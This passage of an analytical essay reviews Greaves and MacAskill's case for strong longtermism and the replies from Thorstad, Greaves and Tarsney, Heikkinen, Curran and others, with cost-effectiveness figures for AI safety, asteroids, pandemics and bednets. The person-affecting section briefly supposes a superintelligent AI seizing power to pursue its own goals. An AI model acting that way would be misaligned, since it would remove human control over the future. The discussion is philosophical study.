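|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey already carried out | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
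| Bednets (near-future benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid estimates have the firmest basis. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million. They suppose that such an impact would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that a warning would cut that risk by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of this size would cost up to $1.2 billion.

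For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill average two published estimates to get a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction over the century. They suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that risk by 1%. They consider this very conservative because the money would fund broad improvements rather than target the most dangerous pathogens.

On the two higher totals, every project beats bednets. On the lowest, the asteroid survey does about twice as well as bednets, but it is finished and nobody can fund it again. Detecting the remaining asteroids does roughly a thousandth as well as bednets, and pandemic preparedness does slightly worse than bednets. AI safety is the only opportunity still open that beats them, by 4,000 to one. Greaves and MacAskill had promised to show that the benefit ratio holds even on this total, and AI safety is the only available project for which they can show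 it.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, well below the median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying the two gives a 0.001% reduction in risk, the same figure they had simply assumed in 2019. The survey lends some support to the 0.1%, but the 1% is their own judgement. Even on their lowest estimate of the number of future lives, AI safety spending would still beat bednets if $1 billion averted more than one catastrophe in 400,000. This result would not hold, however, if the spending made a catastrophe more likely.

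Greaves and MacAskill again offer research and saving as a fallback for anyone who doubts all these projects. They now propose a national fund with a longtermist mission, and cite funds that have lasted, such as the one Texas set up for its schools in 1854. If its yearly risk of failure had been 2%, its chance of surviving until now would have been one in thirty. They don't know of many similar funds that failed, so they doubt that the survivors were merely lucky. But the Texas fund has living beneficiaries to defend it, which a fund for people in the far future would lack.

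### Person-affecting views

The 2021 version also uses AI to answer people who don't think extinction would be a great loss. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill pointed them instead to climate change, world government and AI. Of those three examples, only AI remains in the reply.

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could permanently determine the quality of a long future. A system more intelligent than humans might take power to pursue its own goals, or a dictator might use such a system to dominate the world and then hand control to it. In either case, the new ruler might settle other stars and want an enormous workforce. That workforce might consist mostly of AI systems, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that such systems could have moral status. A large population would then exist with or without a takeover, and AI safety work would make its lives go better. The argument also applies to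 people who expect the average future life to be bad, since they too can want it to be less bad.

The AI figures in the table fit this reply only loosely, because they cover every catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, including those in which humanity dies out and nothing conscious replaces it. On a person-affecting view, such a future contains nobody who is badly off. Only catastrophes that leave a large population living badly count in full, and Greaves and MacAskill don't estimate how common those would be. The margin of 4,000 to one allows them to be fairly rare, but the reply also depends on AI systems being conscious or human subjects being numerous.

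### Five kinds of cluelessness

Even if the numbers favour AI safety, a critic can object that we shouldn't use such numbers. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish five versions of this objection.

*Simple cluelessness* concerns the unforeseeable effects that any act has on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these effects cancel out in expectation. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to say that the funding is no more likely to succeed than to have the opposite effect.

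*Conscious unawareness* means knowing that one has overlooked important considerations. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that overlooking a consideration is like lacking information, and a choice can be reasonable without it. A decision-maker can add a catch-all possibility for everything they haven't thought of. And if better options exist that nobody has considered, the best far-future benefit is higher than Greaves and MacAskill estimate, which helps their argument. This reply defends the medieval longtermist's rationality, but it gives little reason to expect good results. It also doesn't settle what value to give the catch-all.

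The *arbitrariness* objection is a more moderate form of Masrani's complaint. It grants that we may need to assign probabilities, but holds that so little constrains them that the argument merely reflects Greaves and MacAskill's opinions. Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with this objection, and reply by working out what a critic would have to believe. If there were 10^14 future lives and a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and spending $1 billion lowered that chance by only 0.001% of its size, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

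*Imprecision* is the idea that someone with weak evidence should hold a set of probability assignments instead of one. On this view, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every assignment in the set. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set includes the assignment just described, though they are less sure of this than of their reply about arbitrariness.

In *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, Jack found it odd that the paper had no reply to complex cluelessness, where partly foreseeable side effects leave us unsure whether a project does good or harm overall. One reader answered that the discussions of arbitrariness and imprecision cover the problem but fail to solve it, because Greaves and MacAskill say too little about how each project could backfire. This gap is serious because their test case is a benefit that is positive but too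 small. If the set of probability assignments includes even one on which the project does net harm, a larger future only makes that harm greater.

*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and they might favour bednets because the effects are better known. Greaves and MacAskill reply that altruists should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in the difference they make. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn. Adding the same bet on black for the same draw guarantees you $100, although that bet is ambiguous on its own. Likewise, it is already unclear how likely humanity is to die out soon, and preparing for pandemics need not make this less clear. Greaves and MacAskill also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, which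 some philosophers dispute.

### Tiny probabilities

The 2021 version discusses a problem with tiny chances of enormous benefits that the 2019 version hardly covered. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail is that the correct theory of choice permits the safe option.

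Greaves and MacAskill's main reply is that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable consequences. Beckstead and Thomas show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023, first circulated as a working paper in 2020). In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

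One must refuse some swap, accept the final ticket as better than a guaranteed year, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the first response timid and the second reckless. Recklessness is close to what others call fanaticism. A timid theory implies that no prize, however large, could make up for some tiny loss of probability. It can also make the best choice depend on events in distant places and times that the choice cannot affect.

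But Beckstead and Thomas also describe problems with recklessness. Reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite benefit, and they conflict with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. Beckstead and Thomas's result shows that every view has serious problems, which is weaker support than Greaves and MacAskill need. In the forum discussion of Thornley's summary of the paper, one reader argued that anyone who accepts fanaticism should pursue whatever makes infinite value most likely. Longtermists don't reason that way, so they shouldn't defend longtermism by saying that fanaticism is acceptable.

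Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities may not be so small. Wearing a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride guards against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls that fanatical. They argue that society could do better than one in a million, since $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This reply, too, works only for AI, because by their own figures $250 billion for pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 2.2 million, and $1.2 billion for asteroid detection lowers it by one in 300 billion.

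Greaves and MacAskill concede that individual donors face much smaller probabilities. They suppose that $10 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000 and mistakenly conclude that a $10,000 gift would reduce it by one in ten billion. Since $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion, the answer should be one in 100 billion. Their figure would be correct for $1 billion, the sum they use in the AI estimate. Either way, the chance is smaller than the one-in-a-billion chance of benefiting from a seatbelt on a one-mile drive. A participant in the forum discussion objected to judging gifts one at a time, since a single activist hardly ever changes the outcome of a campaign either. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about very small probabilities. They conclude only "tentatively" that fanaticism does not defeat their case.

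In the 2021 conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in the axiological case: the cost-effectiveness figures, the treatment of cluelessness, and the possibility that maximising expected value is too fanatical. In 2019 they thought the most serious objection was "washing out", the idea that the effects of our actions fade over time. Part of that worry still applies to the cost-effectiveness figures, because an estimate of 10^24 expected lives assumes that a civilisation we save now could last for an extremely long time.

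### The revised argument about duty

The deontic thesis now has two clauses to match the axiological one. In the most important decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and one ought to choose an option whose far-future benefits greatly exceed its near-future ones. Greaves and MacAskill also rewrote the stakes-sensitivity argument:

- **P1.** When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint is in the way, and any prerogatives at issue are fairly minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
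- **P2.** The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.

In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill claimed that high stakes tend to override constraints and prerogatives in general. The 2021 version's premise P1 is much easier to accept, because it is consistent with the view that one may always save one's own child and must never torture anyone. They compare it to Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

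P2 is harder to defend. It is most plausible when someone has already decided how much to give and is choosing a recipient, and less clear when the question is how much to give in total. In the second case, Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if morality limits how much we must sacrifice, rich societies are nowhere near the limit. They defend the claim about high stakes "at least" for the two higher population totals, so the duty is less secure than the axiological thesis if the future holds only 10^14 lives.

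Greaves and MacAskill answer anti-aggregative views with the same examples of soldiers, voters and protesters as before, but they credit a referee with the good objection that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives. Bednets don't offer that chance either, because nobody knows in advance whose life a net will save. The objection therefore matters most when the alternative is to treat known patients. On the non-identity problem, they repeat the argument from climate change and do not discuss Mogensen's suggestion that the goodness of new happy lives may justify an act without requiring it.

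In a new footnote, Greaves and MacAskill address the danger that Masrani saw in the first draft. They consider whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, and say it would not. They argue that constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and that in almost every case some other option would do about as much long-term good without an atrocity. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. P1 gives no support to atrocities either, because it applies only where no serious constraint is at stake. The near-absolute constraints rule atrocities out, since the claim about alternatives allows for exceptions.

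### The popular version

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley presented the argument to general readers in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), part of the essay collection *The Long View*. They cite the 2019 draft and stay closer to it than to the rewrite. The thesis still applies "in many situations", and climate change is still one of the examples. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. In their argument about duty, they say that you may refuse to wade into a pond to fetch a child's football but must wade in to save a drowning child, because far more is at stake and the sacrifice is the same.

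Greaves and colleagues use 10^14 expected lives, based on a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. At that total, a £10,000 gift to AI safety does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four for the best near-term charities. They also recommend a $20 billion asteroid deflection system, which would save a life for every $400 spent. In the rewritten paper, finding the remaining large asteroids costs more than $3 million per life at the same total. The first estimate is for a different project and assumes a one in a million chance that an extinction-level asteroid arrives this century. The second assumes a one in 150 million chance of a large impact, which would probably not cause extinction. Even for asteroids, where the evidence is best, the choice of project and source changes the cost of saving a life several thousandfold, enough to determine whether asteroid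 work saves lives more cheaply than bednets.

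## The 2025 book chapter and philosophers' responses since 2021

### How often the thesis holds

Critics find asteroid detection the easiest longtermist project to accept. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad grants it for the sake of argument, then argues that decisions like it are rare.

Thorstad, who also co-edited the 2025 book, targets the axiological thesis as Greaves and MacAskill defined it in 2019. Their 2021 definition covers only the most important decisions people face today. Thorstad kept the more general 2019 wording because he wanted to find out how much further the thesis reaches, without ruling out a wide scope from the start. He narrows the thesis differently, by counting only what he calls "swamping" options, whose expected far-future benefits are close to the best available and larger than the expected near-future effects of any option. This excludes decisions in which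 the best option for the near future happens to be nearly the best for the far future too, much as the second clause of the 2021 definition does.

Thorstad's good case is the decision Congress faced in the early 1990s about whether to fund the Spaceguard Survey. He assumes that the survey cost $70 million, that an asteroid over a kilometre wide hits Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and that the future holds at least 10^13 expected lives. He concludes that the survey saved lives at $7 each or less. But his inputs give about 1,700 lives, or $42,000 each. The $7 figure leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. At $42,000 per life, bednets save more lives per dollar, and the survey does better only if the expected future exceeds roughly 10^14 lives. Many estimates are far higher, so the example may still hold,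 but it is less secure than he suggests.

Thorstad argues that most options are much worse placed. One reason is "rapid diminution", meaning that the probability of a far-future effect may shrink faster than the size of the effect grows. If the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and astronomical effects add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that a bell curve is always the right model. His evidence comes from economists who look for lasting effects of historical events and mostly fail to find them. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations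 by the mid-1950s. Some events do appear to have had lasting effects, such as the African slave trade's effect on social trust, but these findings are disputed, and most of the events also had enormous short-term effects.

This is good evidence that lasting effects are uncommon. But we can't infer from it whether a given action has a one-in-a-million chance of a lasting effect or no chance at all, and Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on chances about that small. Thorstad accepts that rapid diminution is not enough by itself.

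He therefore adds an argument about cancellation, which he calls "washing out", though he means something different from the fading of effects over time. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Someone who knows nothing about an action's long-run value should think good and bad effects equally likely, and weak evidence should move them only a little from that starting point. In a model Thorstad borrows from economics, a forecast that an action will do s units of good should raise one's estimate from zero to only D · s, where

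D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε² / σ_U²).

Here σ_ε² is the variance of the forecast's error and σ_U² is the variance of one's initial uncertainty about the action's value. If σ_ε² is 99 times σ_U², D is 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives counts as ten. Thorstad thinks the error is usually large. Few studies have checked forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, their results are mixed, and most experts decline to forecast rare events over centuries. Value is also harder to predict than a single quantity such as malaria deaths.

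How much this weakens the paper's argument depends on D. With the lowest population total in the 2021 version, AI safety comes out 4,000 times better than bednets, so a D of 1 in 100 would leave it well ahead, and only a D below about 1 in 4,000 would reverse the ranking. Nobody has measured D for AI safety grants, and the model doesn't address the possibility that a grant does harm on balance.

The last of Thorstad's three factors is "option unawareness". A single swamping option is enough to make the thesis true of a decision, so the thesis is more likely to hold when there are more options. Saving the sight of seventeen particular children on exactly the right days might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor comparing half a dozen blindness charities has no idea who those children are. Thorstad thinks a choice can be reasonable without taking account of such options, just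 as someone cornered in an alley does nothing wrong by failing to think of bursting a steam pipe over the attackers.

This bears on the 2021 reply about unawareness, in which Greaves and MacAskill argued that better options nobody has thought of would strengthen their case. If undiscovered options aren't part of the choice, they can't strengthen it. Greaves and MacAskill could still appeal to funding research to discover such options. Thorstad answers that the value of this research depends on how likely it is to find any and how good they would be.

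Thorstad then turns to AI and engineered pandemics, where evidence is much thinner than for asteroids. He argues that if existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe achieves less than it seems to, since another will probably follow, and that if risk is low, a catastrophe is hard to identify and prevent. A longtermist can avoid this dilemma by supposing that risk is high now and will later fall to almost nothing, but that is a substantial claim that needs its own defence. He also cites OpenAI, one of the two recipients Greaves and MacAskill had suggested for Shivani's AI money in 2019. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into the company hoping to make the industry more cautious, then lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. Thorstad suggests that their money may have helped to build dangerous systems. This example makes backfiring, the possibility the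 2021 version had examined least, a concrete one, although one disappointing grant doesn't show that AI safety spending is useless on average.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) assume that the standard argument for longtermism is sound and ask how much it proves. The argument is that technology poses risks to humanity's survival, that society can reduce those risks, and that the size of the future multiplies the value of doing so. They say this most directly supports "minimal" longtermism, the claim that certain decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to reducing those risks. Many longtermists seem to hold the broader "expansive" view.

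| | Minimal | Expansive |
|---|---|---|
| What greatly improves the far future | Possibly only direct work on technological risks | A very wide variety of actions |
| Whose decisions depend on it | Philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, some policymakers | Nearly everyone's, in nearly all situations |
| Spending after which it may stop being true | Perhaps 2% of world output | More than 50%, for at least several decades |

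One can be expansive about one row and minimal about another. Greaves and Tarsney reach few firm conclusions about which rows to accept, and say they often lean different ways. But they consider the arguments for the expansive view much more speculative than those for the minimal view.

If, as on the first row, work on technological risks is the only thing that helps, then "impact on the far future is what matters most" is true but misleading. Saying that impact on those risks matters most would be more informative and less likely to attract money to hopeless projects with distant goals. The 2021 figures fit this worry fairly well, because AI safety was the only project still open to funding that beat bednets on every population total. Greaves and Tarsney think the list of things that help is somewhat longer. Better education might produce voters who demand better policies and scientists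 who can carry them out, and better forecasting might reveal dangers sooner. They are less persuaded that faster economic growth would get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. If the values of powerful institutions are improving, growth might bring advanced AI before those institutions are ready for it.

Whether longtermism bears on everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast depends on the second row. Thorstad discusses Greaves and Tarsney's argument that it might, because one could buy cheaper cereal and donate the difference to work on existential risk. If that work is ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, donating even pennies matters more than breakfast, but if it is only a few orders better, it may not. With 10^24 future lives, the 2021 estimates make AI safety 40 trillion times as good as bednets (more than thirteen orders of magnitude). With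 10^14 lives, they make it 4,000 times as good. A reader who distrusts the large totals can therefore accept that AI safety is the best use of Shivani's money and still choose cereal on ordinary grounds.

The third row concerns sacrifice. If an argument implied that society should spend 80% of its output on the far future, many people would see that as a reason to reject its premises. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of the next dollar, but they do not estimate how quickly that value falls as the best projects receive enough funding.

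### Anti-aggregative objections

Thorstad, Greaves and Tarsney all discuss which options are best. Karri Heikkinen and Emma Curran accept, at least for the sake of argument, that longtermist options are best, but deny that we ought to choose them.

Heikkinen (2022) replies to the 2019 draft in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. In one example, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical care. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for centuries and reach at least a million people. On anti-aggregative views, she must save the life. These include "partially aggregative" views, on which many people's claims can add up against one person's if each is serious enough by comparison. Ten people facing severe disability can together outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Heikkinen thinks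 preventing extinction may be similar to funding the foundation, since coming into existence is arguably a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty.

Sarah's choice is closer to Shivani's. She can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would give cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it would have a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen judges claims by each person's prospects, so a near-certain benefit gives someone a much stronger claim than a tiny chance of a similar one. On this view, Sarah should give to GiveDirectly.

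A view that always preferred the strongest individual claim would sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one identified person. In a footnote, Heikkinen avoids this by treating the strongest claim as only one of several considerations, and by stipulating that the AI donation is better in expectation "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". Greaves and MacAskill say that the difference is overwhelming, so anyone who accepts their numbers could hold Heikkinen's moderate view and still send the money to AI research. On that view, Sarah's case is an objection only to a much weaker longtermism.

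Greaves and MacAskill had replied that anti-aggregative views implausibly seem to rule out duties to fight or vote when doing so brings each other person only a tiny benefit. Heikkinen answers that most such views ignore small benefits only when a much stronger claim competes with them. You may have a duty to vote, but if you pass someone dying on the way to the polling station, you should stop and help. This seems a sufficient answer about voting, but it is less convincing about the soldier, whose very strong claim not to be killed competes with a tiny benefit to each fellow citizen. To explain a duty to fight, an anti-aggregative view needs some other source of obligation, perhaps fairness or citizenship. Heikkinen suggests a citizen's duty in the case of voting, without endorsing it.

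Curran (2025) generalizes the objection in *Longtermism and aggregation*. In Curran's example, Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that lowers the risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, so each has a very weak claim compared with a patient's. Curran does not think the 100 million people's claims may be added together. We would have to cross a slightly dangerous road to save a choking child, which suggests that a tiny risk of death is not relevant when someone else is almost sure to die.

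One could instead judge by outcomes, counting how many people will die, whoever they turn out to be. This usually favours prevention. If each of the 100 million ran a separate risk, Arthur could expect about 50 people to die without the research. But in a catastrophe the risks are linked, so either everyone dies or nobody does, and the research will almost certainly save no one. Curran concludes that Arthur should treat the ten under all four combinations (looking at prospects or outcomes, with no aggregation or partial aggregation). This also gives her a reply to Mogensen, who had doubted that aggregation was a serious problem for longtermism because the objection seemed to rule out vaccinating a population. Ordinary diseases kill some people and spare others, so a vaccination campaign can be expected to save somebody.

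Floods and volcanoes look more like catastrophes, and here the charge of proving too much returns in a harder form. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million inhabitants of a city. A government can protect them or pay for one patient, Donald, to have life-saving treatment. Her argument seems to favour Donald, but surely the government should protect the city. She has two ways out:

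- A government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because some disaster will probably strike somewhere and the programme will then save people. Curran thinks that longtermists would need impractically many projects to reach similar confidence.
- Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work when disaster comes. Given enough time they will probably save someone, whereas our power over the far future stays weak however long we wait.

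The first answer counts against AI safety work, at least on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were 0.1%, their minimum, even removing the risk completely would have a 99.9% chance of saving nobody. Curran admits that this answer has awkward results elsewhere. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives falls short of near certainty unless one allows some aggregation, and a useless project could be justified by attaching it to a successful programme. Her second answer seems to allow one longtermist project, since a permanent and effective asteroid defence would resemble earthquake-proofing much more than AI research. Curran accepts that looking at outcomes can favour some reliable long-term projects. When she looks at prospects, she finds that contractualism, the anti-aggregative theory she discusses, largely rules out attending to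 the welfare of future people, and she says that this may be too great a loss to accept.

None of this affects the axiological thesis, which Greaves and MacAskill care about more. Heikkinen replies that knowing which option is best would be of little use if choosing it were wrong. But Heikkinen ultimately advises longtermists to argue against anti-aggregative views, because accommodating them would mean giving up too many actual projects. Longtermists who took that advice would be abandoning the hope that people with very different moral theories could all accept the deontic thesis.

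### A weaker claim for general readers

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for a wide audience, defends a much weaker view than strong longtermism, namely that improving the distant future should be one of our main moral priorities today. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review, points out that MacAskill is "sympathetic" to the stronger view and suggests that he held back for marketing reasons. The two views differ in substance, because someone persuaded by Thorstad or Curran could reject the stronger one and still call the long term *a* key priority. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, lists the paper and the book together as the canonical defences of longtermism.

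### *Essays on Longtermism*

The paper finally appeared in a volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, which has an introduction and 30 further chapters and is free to read. Greaves and MacAskill's chapter comes straight after the introduction, and much of the first part of the book is a debate about it. Four chapters on value follow, and then three that criticise the deontic thesis.

Curran's chapter is the first of those three. In another, Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, and distinguishes harming future people from failing to benefit them. In the other, Stefan Riedener argues that authenticity, meaning and the danger of alienation give us reasons to care less about people in the far future, though this may be compatible with the weaker claim in *What We Owe the Future*.

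Later chapters cover what longtermism would change in practice. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, so longtermism has only a limited role in the case for that spending. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard argument may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. That fits the 2021 reply on fanaticism, which relied on society having a much better chance of averting a catastrophe than any single donor.

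In the chapter, Greaves and MacAskill still defend both the axiological and the deontic thesis. Curran, who cited it before publication, reports that they derive an obligation from the stakes-sensitivity argument, and that they expect at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation and at least a quadrillion on a more reasonable one. The 100 trillion figure matches the lowest total in the 2021 version. Her paraphrase is poor evidence that they lowered their other 2021 estimate, which was 10^24. "Quadrillion" normally means 10^15, which was their 2019 estimate, but in older British usage it meant 10^24.

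### Reception of the book

The Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition on the book in September 2025. In its *Summary thread* (2025), contributors described their chapters to help entrants choose one to answer. Shakked Noy, who wrote a chapter with Ilan Noy, said there that mainstream economics had produced little useful longtermist research and would not produce much in the foreseeable future.

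Some forum readers doubted that the collection would change what anyone does. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* judges the essays by whether they offer something new and useful for deciding what to do. It counts a call for more research as useful if the question is important enough. To show that this standard isn't unfairly high, it gives the original idea of longtermism as an example that would meet the standard.

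*Longtermism*, a response to the chapter, expresses doubt that the public needs arguments this deep. It cites the chapter's discussion of the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism, and remarks that not many people are waiting for a better decision theory before they let longtermist principles guide them. This is probably right about the public, but it doesn't help someone in Shivani's position, whose choice between bednets and AI safety may depend on whether avoiding fanaticism is worth those drawbacks.

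*Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* raises a more basic objection. Longtermists usually rank all possible futures on a single scale of value. The essay draws on Larry Temkin, whose examples cast doubt on the assumption that "better than" is transitive, and on Ruth Chang, who argues that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. If either is right, there may be no single scale on which to compare a life saved now with a slightly safer future. Giving up transitivity would also give a way out of Beckstead and Thomas's paradox about tiny probabilities, since one could accept that each ticket the devil offers is better than the one before and still deny that the last is better than the first.
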